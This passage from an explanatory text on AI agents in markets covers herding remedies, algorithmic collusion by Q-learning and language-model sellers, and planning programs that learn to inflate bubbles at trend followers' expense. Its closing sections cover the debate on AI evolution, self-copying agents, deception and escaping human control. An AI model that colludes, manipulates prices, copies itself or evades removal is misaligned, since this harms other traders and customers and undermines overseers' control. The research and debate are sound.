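Kohli compared remedies by measuring the five-day falls caused by agents that managed 5 per cent of the market. The measure for each remedy was the fall that only 1 per cent of five-day periods exceeded.

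| Change | Effect on the extreme fall |
|---|---|
| ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | no clear effect |
| much more personal advice | +6% |
| a lot of random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| trades spread over five days | −24% |
| a cap on the agents' combined trading on hectic days | −35% |
| different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

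The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. Its most effective part depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the extreme fall by 65 per cent, and slower trading reduced it by 19 per cent. When every agent cut its holdings after a loss, slower trading reduced the fall by 34 per cent, and varying the settings had no clear effect, probably because clients with different portfolios already reach the threshold at different times.

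Having several providers protects against an error by one of them. When Kohli made one provider's model wrongly pessimistic for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05 per cent if that provider served 80 per cent of the agents, and by 0.19 per cent if it served 10 per cent. If the same false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent however the agents were divided among them.

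The speed of the original shock also matters. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. In 2020 they deepened a fall of 39.7 per cent by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008 they made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market bottomed.

*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) similarly argues that the danger comes from how alike algorithms are, rather than how many there are. It warns regulators against requiring every firm to use one standard risk model. Kohli's results support that warning, since a shared risk rule did far more harm in the simulation than a shared source of opinions.

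The sizes of the falls are much less certain than the comparison. The extreme fall in the unmodified market was 1.41 per cent in one set of runs and 1.95 per cent in another. The agents follow programmed rules and have correlated views. They are not language models, for which nobody yet has comparable data. Kohli also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales or buy what they sell.

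### Would anyone trade against the herd?

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three kinds of agent by trial and error on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Arbitrageurs earned rewards for steady returns, manipulators for frequent trading and herd-followers for following recent price movements. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of large losses, and manipulators had the fewest but longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest returns relative to risk.

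The agents in the experiment never interacted. Each trained alone on past prices that its trades could not change, so the results don't show that arbitrageurs calm a market or that herd-followers disturb it only briefly. The results are also preliminary. The paper mentions five training runs per setting in one place and a single run in another, and one version of the arbitrageur stopped trading on two of the cryptocurrencies.

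A theoretical companion, by Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, adds the missing interaction and reverses both conclusions. In its simplest form, the change in price at time $t$ is

$$r_t=\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1})+\eta_t$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1})$ is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, and $\eta_t$ is random news. If $\beta$ is positive, herd-followers push the price further the way it last moved. If it is negative, other traders push it back. When $\beta$ is as large as the typical news, a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average with herding and 1.2 periods with traders pushing back. Both markets have exactly the same volatility, so a regulator who watches only volatility cannot tell them apart. Comparing each movement with the one before would reveal the difference.

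Profit-seeking traders join the herd in this model because they earn money by buying just before the herd-followers do. The more of them join, the longer price movements last and the more each one earns. This result depends on the model leaving out any outside standard of value. If it included one, value investors would have a reason to buy when the herd has pushed the price too low.

In Aldridge's model, market makers trade against the herd because they earn a fee for it, but they all leave at once when too many traders join the herd. In one example, they leave when the herd's capital reaches 0.51 units and return only after it drops below 0.21. Removing the trader who pushed it to 0.51 would therefore not bring them back. Aldridge tested the mathematics by simulation, not against real departures, but the withdrawal of market makers in August 2007 would fit the pattern.

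### When the loop forms outside finance

A similar failure can occur without prices or borrowed money if a trigger reaches many agents, they respond in the same way, and their response strengthens the trigger. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute and agents normally send 900. When a request fails, the agent sends it twice in the next minute to be safe.

| Requests that fail at first | One minute later | Two minutes later | Three minutes later |
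|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |

The server recovers from the smaller overload by itself. After the larger one, failures keep growing even though ordinary demand never exceeds capacity. If half the agents gave up after a failure, the overload of 120 would be gone within two minutes. It would also disappear if the agents spread their repeat requests over ten minutes, because the 240 repeats would add only 24 requests a minute. Running the agents on five different models would not help if all five sent everything twice.

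Purchasing agents could cause the same problem. If each responds to news of a shortage by ordering extra stock, the orders make the shortage worse and the news more alarming. Agents that move their clients' savings at the first sign of withdrawals from a bank could start a bank run.

Many shared errors lack the last part of the loop. If 100,000 copies of an agent misread the same tax form, the total harm may be large, but one wrong return doesn't make the next more likely. A shared response can also weaken its trigger. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, the road that nearly all the agents avoided became the faster one, which gave them a reason to turn back.

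## When learning agents plan ahead or collude

In Farmer's equations, strategies follow fixed rules and only their capital changes. Farmer based this assumption partly on Prediction Company, whose programs had developed through years of trial and error and did not reason about each new situation. Human investors do reason, but Farmer guessed that experience and culture usually influence them more. An AI agent built on a language model can reason much more freely. It can consider what other agents are about to do and change its strategy before losing any money. It may also discover that all the agents earn more when they all compete less aggressively.

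### Farmer's super-agent

Farmer imagines a "super-agent" that knows every other trader's strategy and capital, understands how prices form and has all the available information. It could simulate the whole market, make the best possible price forecasts and profit from them. Its program would have to be at least as complex as all the others combined, because it would contain them.

A second super-agent that knew about the first could simulate the market with the first one in it, and a third could do the same with the second. Farmer conjectures that if all traders were super-agents with perfect knowledge of one another, the market would reach the equilibrium of standard theory, where nobody's forecasts are systematically wrong. The strategies used at equilibrium might be simple, but Farmer suspects that traders would need infinitely complex ones to reach it.

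Farmer concludes that real markets have no super-agents, because good traders work hard to keep their strategies secret. Traders can only guess at each other's methods, which may force everyone to use increasingly complicated strategies just to stay even. The resources needed to model the market are another obstacle. If modelling takes a lot of them, traders specialise in a few patterns and nobody exploits every pattern.

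Widely available AI models weaken the argument from secrecy. A trader who wants to know how 100,000 agents built on one model will react to a headline can rent the model and prompt it with the headline. With a hundred answers, the trader can estimate the share of agents that will buy, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The simulation is also simpler than Farmer's argument suggests, because simulating 100,000 copies requires only one copy and a list of the differences between them. The forecast would be rough, because those differences include customers' private instructions, holdings and capital, but a rough forecast can still earn a profit, as with strategy A earlier.

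When agents share a model, they benefit less than an outsider does. If they all use the model to predict one another, they reach the same conclusion and place the same orders at the same time, which lowers everyone's profit.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competitors collude when they earn more by holding back than they would by competing. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that trading algorithms can sustain collusion without either.

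The simulated market contains noise traders, a market maker, long-term investors who mostly ignore news, and a few speculators with private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on this information reveals much of it through the price, which reduces the other speculators' profits. A cartel of speculators would trade less heavily and earn more over time.

The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table with an expected payoff for every combination of situation and action. After each trade, it moves the relevant entry partway towards the actual result. It usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries another, and it does this less often over time.

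In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes trading programs that earned more than competing traders would when noise was low or high, but not at levels in between. Dou and colleagues attribute the two cases to different mechanisms.

When noise is low, the programs punish one another for trading too aggressively. Each has learned that if it does so, the price crosses a threshold and the others start to trade aggressively too. It therefore gives up some immediate profit to avoid the punishment.

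The four traders in the earlier crowding example show why this requires low noise. Each earns 625 dollars a round when all four limit their purchases, but a trader who buys more while the others hold back earns 977. The extra buying pushes the price up by 0.69 per cent instead of 0.5. If other influences typically move the price by 0.05 per cent, the others notice at once. If those influences move it by 1 per cent, the difference takes about 114 rounds to reach two standard errors, and by then the fourth trader has made an extra 40,000 dollars. The others can retaliate by returning to full competition, where everyone earns 400 dollars a round, but they would have to give up some of their own profits for about 178 rounds to cancel the gain.

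When noise is high, the programs trade cautiously because of a learning bias. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 10 dollars. An aggressive trade earns 12 on average, but each result is either 112 or −88, depending on luck. A program starts with the correct averages in its table and gives each new result a weight of 10 per cent. One bad result lowers the entry for aggressive trading from 12 to 2. The program then switches to cautious trades, so it gets no new results that could correct the entry unless it experiments. A lucky result does no lasting damage, because the program keeps trading aggressively and later results correct the entry. If luck changed the result by only 1 dollar either way, the entry could never fall below 11, and the program would never abandon aggressive trading.

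A biased program gives up profit it could have earned alone, but all the programs gain when they make the same mistake. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls these "homogenized" learning biases. Goldstein calls punishment "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and the market less liquid.

Collusion is absent at intermediate levels of noise, probably because breaches are too hard to detect and bad luck is too mild to make the programs avoid aggressive trading.

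A regulator could tell the two mechanisms apart by making one program trade aggressively for a while. Programs that punish would respond, while biased programs that had stopped experimenting would keep trading as before. Making the programs experiment more would correct the bias but could leave punishment intact. Hiding individual trades would make punishment harder, though the bias would remain.

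### Planned exploitation of trend followers

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. Versions with a planning module also anticipate how an action now will change later opportunities. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, put these planning programs in a market with trend followers (called positive-feedback investors in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026).

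The programs learned to exaggerate real rises in an asset's value. They bought together, let the trend followers push the price higher, and then sold until it returned to the asset's true value. They also learned to profit from exaggerated falls. They did not communicate, and nobody had told them to manipulate prices.

This happened when trend followers responded strongly to price movements. A calculation under Farmer's price rule suggests why. The liquidity is again 100 million dollars. Speculators buy stock worth 1 million dollars, wait one step and sell it. After a price rise, trend followers buy a fixed amount for each 1 per cent of the rise, and after a fall they sell in the same proportion.

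| | Trend followers buy $0.5 million per 1% rise | Trend followers buy $0.8 million per 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Price after speculators buy | +1.00% | +1.00% |
| Price after trend followers respond | +1.50% | +1.80% |
| Price at which speculators sell | +0.75% | +1.44% |
| Speculators' profit | −$2,500 | +$4,400 |

The scheme breaks even when trend followers buy about 620,000 dollars' worth for each 1 per cent rise in the price. With the stronger response, the price eventually returns to where it started. The trend followers lose 14,400 dollars, of which the speculators get 4,400 and the market maker 10,000.

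Coordinating on a bubble is harder than trading gently. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would rather sell before the others than follow the original plan. It is also hard to punish a speculator that refuses to take part, because if no large bubble forms, the others have little to take away from it. The programs overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which resemble the thresholds in the earlier study but, according to Goldstein, need more to sustain them.

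The model also includes traders who would normally correct the price but have limited funds. With enough money, they could sell into the bubble and make it unprofitable, much as well-funded value investors steady the price in Scholl and colleagues' market.

Economists have known for decades that informed investors might exploit trend followers. In a 1990 model by DeLong and colleagues, which Farmer discusses, rational investors amplify trends to do this. Farmer doubted the model's realism because its rational investors knew perfectly how prices form, which implicitly includes knowing everyone else's strategy and capital. The planning programs weaken that objection because they found a similar scheme by trial and error, and needed to learn only how prices respond to their own trades.

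### Language models that set prices

Most evidence on collusion between language models comes from pricing experiments, where each agent sells a product and chooses its price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. The high prices were partly due to the agents' concern about starting a price war, which suggests that they can anticipate punishment without first experiencing it.

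Operators increasingly let software improve an agent's instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) simulated markets with two LLM sellers to see how this affects pricing. Each seller could see its own costs, sales and profits, but only its competitor's prices. Both followed the same general instructions. After each round of simulations, another language model studied both sellers' complete records and rewrote the instructions. Tian forbade this model to use the instructions to pass secret messages.

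Even with their original instructions, the agents charged more than competing sellers would. After three rounds of rewriting those instructions, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of monopoly profit. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3 per cent of the time. The rewriting made collusion more stable and its profits more evenly shared, but total profit did not change significantly. The new instructions advised the agents to keep a steady discount to their competitor's price, avoid identical prices and look for the highest prices the market would bear. The behaviour carried over to markets with different demand.

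The two sellers in this experiment were not fully independent, because a single optimiser used both sellers' records to advise them both. This setup resembles a software supplier that serves two competing shops and tunes its product to raise its customers' profits. The experiment is weaker evidence about shops that each tune their own agent. Testing that case would require a separate optimiser for each seller, with access to only that seller's records.

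### Learning time, rivals and newcomers

Q-learning needs many rounds, so whether it is fast enough to matter in a real market depends on how often the program acts. Suppose a program's table has 100 situations and 15 actions, and it must try each action in each situation 100 times. That takes 150,000 rounds. At one round per trading day, this is about 600 years, and no market stays the same for that long. At one round per second, it is less than seven trading days. A firm can also train a program in a simulator, but the program then learns to collude with simulated rivals, and the real ones may behave differently. Speed is less of a problem for language models, which reached high prices quickly in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

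Another objection is that collusion needs few competitors. Tian's markets had two sellers, and the speculators in both studies by Dou and colleagues formed a small group. In the crowding example, we can calculate how patient $N$ traders must be to keep their purchases down. If everyone sees a breach at once and responds with full competition forever, restraint holds as long as each trader gives the next round at least this much weight relative to the current one:

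$$\delta^*=\frac{(N+1)^2}{(N+1)^2+4N}$$

The required weight is 0.53 for two traders, 0.61 for four, 0.96 for 100 and 0.996 for 1,000. A trader who acts daily and discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gives the next day a weight of about 0.9998, so even a thousand such traders would be patient enough to collude.

Detecting breaches is a bigger obstacle. If a thousand traders jointly held back, each would buy 500 dollars' worth of stock. A trader who bought twice as much would almost double its profit but move the price by only an extra 0.0005 per cent, too little for anyone to notice. Large groups of independent agents are therefore unlikely to sustain collusion by punishing breaches. A shared learning bias or common instructions could still lead them to hold back together, since neither requires anyone to detect a breach.

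Restraint also attracts newcomers. Four traders leave a return of 0.2 per cent when they compete and 0.5 per cent when they collude, so a small newcomer earns two and a half times as much per dollar when they collude. If the established traders hold back only because of a learning bias, nothing stops the newcomer from growing. If they punish aggressive trading, the newcomer can grow until its orders move the price enough to trigger the punishment. Collusion should therefore last longest in niches that are hard to enter, such as those that need expensive data or very fast connections.

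The hardest objection to answer is that the simulated markets are so simple. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets because the algorithms, unlike human subjects, don't detect whether they are in an experiment. This answers only part of the objection, because the algorithm may be the same but a real market has different opponents, new entrants and changing rules. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot yet check these findings against real trading.

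Results for one kind of AI may not hold for another either. The European Central Bank has published simulations in which language models act as investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Each investor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. When several expectations were equally reasonable, the models did not settle on the same one, and they coordinated poorly. Agents must agree on what counts as a breach to punish it, so this kind of disagreement could also prevent collusion.

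Regulators have begun to take the possibility seriously. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though he mentioned herding as something to watch (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a November 2026 speech, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning is compatible with his earlier statement because it concerns what such agents could do.

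### What fixed coefficients miss

With the same capital, the four traders in the crowding example can earn either 625 or 400 dollars each, depending on whether one of them has recently stopped colluding. A model that tracks only capital predicts the same profit in both cases. The coefficients can change in a single step when a price crosses the threshold that triggers punishment, whereas Farmer expects them to change only slowly with capital.

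The equations also predict too much growth, because in them agents reinvest until the return disappears. Colluding agents stop earlier, and so does a single trader who limits capital to maximise profit. Farmer says that the growth equation no longer applies even in the single trader's case.

Part of this problem can be fixed. A rule such as "trade gently unless the price has recently crossed a threshold" still counts as a strategy in Farmer's sense, and a forecaster could estimate one set of coefficients for periods of restraint and another for price wars. But the forecaster would also need to know what triggers a switch between them, and data from a long period of restraint contain no examples of switches.

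Agents that respond to the forecast itself cause a different problem. Suppose 60 per cent of agents would use a certain server tonight if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast persuades half a percentage point of them to stay away. If the operator publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, only 30 per cent turn up. A forecast of 40 per cent would be exactly right. In general, if the unpublished figure is $u$ and the response is $b$, the correct forecast is

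$$f=\frac{u}{1+b}$$

So agents that react to forecasts can still be predictable, but only if the forecaster knows how strongly they react. The forecaster can't learn this from measurements taken before anyone published a forecast. Trial and error won't find the right forecast either if $b$ is greater than 1. When the operator publishes last night's attendance as tonight's forecast, each error is larger than the one before, until attendance swings between zero and full capacity. The warning in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues was self-defeating in a similar way.

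Fixed rules remain a fair approximation for agents that finish learning before they enter the market. A Q-learning program that no longer experiments or updates its table is as fixed as any trading rule of the 1990s, even if it has learned to collude. Fixed rules also describe agents that must follow rules set by their operators, such as the risk limits in Kohli's simulation or a mutual fund's target proportions. They also work reasonably well for large groups of small, independent agents that can't detect one another's actions or gain much by anticipating them.

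For other agents, the forecaster has to compare the length of the forecast with the time between changes to the agents' rules. If an operator revises its agents' instructions every three months, a forecast for next week can usually treat them as fixed, but a forecast for next year cannot. A language model can act differently when it reads something new, even if its software hasn't changed, so even a forecast for next week may fail if the agents read it.

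## What copies and removes AI agents: selection and design

A trading strategy's profits stay in its account until somebody withdraws them, so the strategy grows by default. An agent population grows only if its operator decides to run more copies, and that decision may have little to do with what the agents earn.

### Profit, funding and the number of agents

In its simplest form, Farmer's growth rule gives the change in a strategy's capital over one time step as

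$$\Delta c = a\,g+\gamma$$

where $g$ is the profit and, as before, $a$ is the reinvestment rate and $\gamma$ the inflow of outside money. For AI agents, $c$ can stand for the fund from which an operator pays to run one type of agent. A larger fund pays for more copies.

Suppose an operator puts 10,000 dollars into each of two types of AI agent, invoice agents and travel agents. After paying for computing, the invoice agents earn 5 per cent of their fund each month and the travel agents lose 5 per cent of theirs.

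| Rule | Invoice agents' fund after two years | Travel agents' fund after two years |
|---|---|---|
| all profits and losses stay in the fund | $32,300 | $2,900 |
| 5% of profits and losses stay in the fund, and travel agents get another $1,000 a month | $10,600 | $32,700 |

The operator spends the invoice agents' earnings elsewhere and covers most of the travel agents' losses, perhaps to win customers before its rivals do. With the extra money, the unprofitable travel agents end up with a population three times as large as that of the profitable invoice agents.

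Low reinvestment slows selection even when nobody adds money. If all profits and losses stay in the funds, the invoice agents' fund becomes ten times as large as the travel agents' in 23 months. If only 5 per cent stay, this takes 38 years.

A steady subsidy can also keep a losing type alive indefinitely. If the travel agents bear all their losses but receive 1,000 dollars a month, their fund levels off at 20,000 dollars, where the monthly loss equals the subsidy. Like the plants in Farmer's table, they depend on outside money, and their losses can support other agents.

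At the other extreme, software could have a much higher reinvestment rate than any fund. An operator with one profitable agent could start a thousand copies the next day, given enough computing power and customers.

Farmer concedes that capital allocation is hard to model exactly because people decide it, but he relies on the fact that people like money and tend to stay with what has worked. Operators probably do too, but an operator can raise $a$ from zero to ten in one meeting, and Farmer's theory doesn't explain $\gamma$. Where funding dominates, the growth rule is still correct as bookkeeping, but a forecaster would learn more from the operators' budgets than from the agents' profits.

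### Innovation without a breeding barrier

New types of agent also arise differently from new species. Trading strategies can blend because they have no breeding barrier, though Farmer suggests that shared culture and the cost of knowledge may keep them in clusters. Agents mix even more easily, because a developer can combine the instructions of one agent, the tools of another and the model behind a third. If the new agent succeeds, it is unclear which of the three original types has grown.

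The other difference Farmer identifies is that people look for new strategies when they need them. Farmer calls this Lamarckian and presumes that it is much faster than random variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models this presumption. Each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions, and in each generation the environment determines which one succeeds for every member. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share $p$ of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed.

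When a share $f$ choose the first action instead, the lineage loses

$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

of its logarithmic growth per generation. With $p = 0.7$ and an even split, the loss is 0.08, so the lineage falls behind the best one by about 8 per cent per generation.

The model compares three ways to recover this loss:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population has to wait for a better lineage to spread. If the best lineage starts at a thousandth of the size of the evenly split one, it needs about 84 generations to catch up. If it starts at a millionth, it needs about 168.
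- Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and their offspring inherit the improvement, so it no longer matters how rare the best behaviour was at first.
- Under agent-directed evolution, each individual also creates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of these and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Adding variants always helps, but each extra variant helps less than the one before. In the most favourable case, going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

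Speed helps only if the test measures the right thing. Suppose the true probability is still 0.7 but the agents' test uses 0.9. A lineage that starts with an even split will quickly move towards 0.9, where its loss is 0.15, almost twice what it was at the start. Its test scores improve as it moves, and having more variants gets it there sooner. Natural selection acts on actual results, so it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

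### Twenty agents and two payment rules

Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection on language-model agents directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

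Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

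The agents received no feedback and had no memory. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payment rule, so neither could have planned the outcome.

A neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

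| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in round 1 | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy in round 25 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer in round 1 | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer in round 25 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The neutral condition matters because the effects of rewriting aren't random. Even without selection, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, possibly because the model tends to make instructions more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. Accuracy in the market that fined errors reached 94 per cent, which is fairly compared with 67 rather than 38, so selection may account for only about half of the improvement. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against any tendency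 of rewriting to raise accuracy and left it 57 points below the neutral level. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both accuracy results and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use where errors were fined.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though selection there did not depend on it. The model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, so prompts that save tokens also cause errors. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from selection. Successful prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

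An operator could prevent this by checking answers. In the final round, the accurate population used 443 tokens per answer and made errors 6 per cent of the time, while the silent population used 160 tokens and made errors 90 per cent of the time. If an operator charged agents one unit per token and also charged them for errors, accurate agents would do better once the average charge per error exceeded about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units for each error caught, the operator would have to check about two thirds of the answers.

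The experiment also shows that selection can continue while the average agent loses money. An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and in the last round the average agent still used 160 and lost 60 units. The population survived because each replacement for a bankrupt agent started with 1,000 units. About two agents went bankrupt per round, so replacements added roughly 100 units per agent per round, as much as the agents received for their answers. In terms of Farmer's rule, funding kept the number of agents at 20, and profit determined only which prompts the experimenters copied.

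Selection also reduced variety. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. In the neutral condition, where only chance removed lineages, more than six survived. Operators who keep copying their cheapest agent could create a monoculture even if they started with twenty different designs.

The agents competed only for a place among the five that the experimenters copied from. They didn't trade, communicate or share a resource. Each agent's income would have been the same without the other 19, so none of this is predation. In a gain matrix for this market, every effect of one agent on another's income would be zero.

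### Breeders and ecosystems

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment for a dispute about whether AI will evolve beyond human control. The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will push them to delegate more and more to AI. He argues that agents with weak constraints will tend to outperform the rest because they have more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more. Hendrycks predicts that organisations will copy what works and that, after many generations, the most influential agents will be selfish.

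*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors has behaved selfishly, regardless of its intentions.

Whether weakly constrained agents succeed depends on the penalties. If breaking the law earns an extra 1,000 dollars but carries a 1 per cent chance of a 200,000-dollar fine, the operator loses a net 1,000 dollars per violation on average. Competition then favours law-abiding agents, provided operators take the fine into account when they decide what to copy.

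The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025, in *The Selfish Machine*, that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, according to Human Progress. House cats are only partly domesticated because they often choose their own mates. People decide which AI systems to copy, and they generally want helpful and obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if highly intelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

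Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in 2026 on what they call evolvable AI. In the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they contrast two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses an example of breeding and an example of selection that nobody directs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, creates a modified version and tests it. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. In Tierra, a simulated world, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them. Parasites evolved there,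 followed by parasites of those parasites.

Müller and colleagues doubt that developers who breed AI can stay in control of it. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while many agents can write software and use online accounts.

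They also disagree about what happens when thousands of people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues think openly available models, which anyone can copy and modify, look more like an ecosystem than a farm. Some users will favour models that attract attention or evade filters, whatever the developer wanted. Boudry regards this as selective breeding by many people, which is how most crops and dog breeds came about. Because breeders want different things, their choices should produce many types of model rather than one dangerous type.

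This reply works only if the breeders' aims differ, as they did among dog owners, who wanted hunters, guards and companions. If thousands of operators all copy whichever agent earns the most, they apply a single criterion, even though each makes a deliberate choice. People also acted as breeders in the token market, where they wrote the payment rule and controlled every replacement, yet the resulting agents were wrong nine times out of ten. Control over reproduction therefore prevents bad results only if the people in control also measure what they care about.

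Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behaviour in tests may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true but notes that animal breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that it gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks models are only imitating human writing when they deceive, since they gain nothing for themselves by it, and he expects developers to train it away. But selection doesn't require an agent to gain or want anything, and the silent calculators' prompts spread even though the calculators wanted nothing. Whether deceptive agents spread depends on how often people catch them and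 whether operators then stop copying them.

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They add that this ability did not evolve. Self-copying would provide the reproduction that an ecosystem scenario needs, but evolution also requires that copies differ and pass on their differences.

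If agents began to reproduce on their own, any imperfect attempt to remove them would favour those best at avoiding removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues accept this and conclude that humans must have complete control over AI reproduction. Boudry also accepts it, but expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

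Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so in practice his position is closer to that of Müller and colleagues than the argument suggests. They differ mainly on how soon such agents might appear and how much precaution is justified. Müller and colleagues want regulation based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution has also done harm, for instance by delaying nuclear power and COVID vaccines.

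### Prompt, agent, model or company

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection can hold at several levels at once, and different processes copy and remove AI at each level. Part of the dispute comes from treating "AI" as a single thing that evolves.

| Unit | What creates more of it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | operators reuse or rewrite it | operators discard it |
| agent, including its model, tools and memory | its operator starts more copies | its operator shuts it down or stops paying for it |
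| model | operators and customers choose it | its supplier withdraws it |
| company | revenue and investment let it expand | it goes bankrupt or another company buys it |

In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the prompt was the unit of selection because it was the only thing that varied and the only thing that replacements inherited. The underlying model stayed the same, so selection could change how agents used its abilities but not the abilities themselves.

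Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's view that in AI development "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. This describes how a laboratory trains a model, but not how operators later keep some agents and drop others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats a line of successive models as the thing that evolves, but applies this part of the theory only where explicit assumptions about inheritance, variation and selection hold.

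Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Suppose a company charges its internal teams for tokens and doesn't check their agents' answers. If one round of the experiment corresponds to a day, silent prompts could take over in less than a month. Customers would then receive mostly wrong answers, and some would move to a competitor that checks its agents' work. Competition between companies would therefore select against silent prompts, but only after customers noticed the wrong answers. If every company saved tokens the same way, customers would have no better competitor to move to.

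A test of the model alone would miss this, because the same model can get 94 per cent or 10 per cent of answers right, depending on its prompt. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore argue that regulators should assess the whole system around a model. They also think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply in regulation without measurable thresholds. The growth rule suggests some things to measure: how much of an agent's earnings pays for more copies, who can start those copies, and how much of the population would remain if the operator stopped funding it.

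### When growth needs a minimum population

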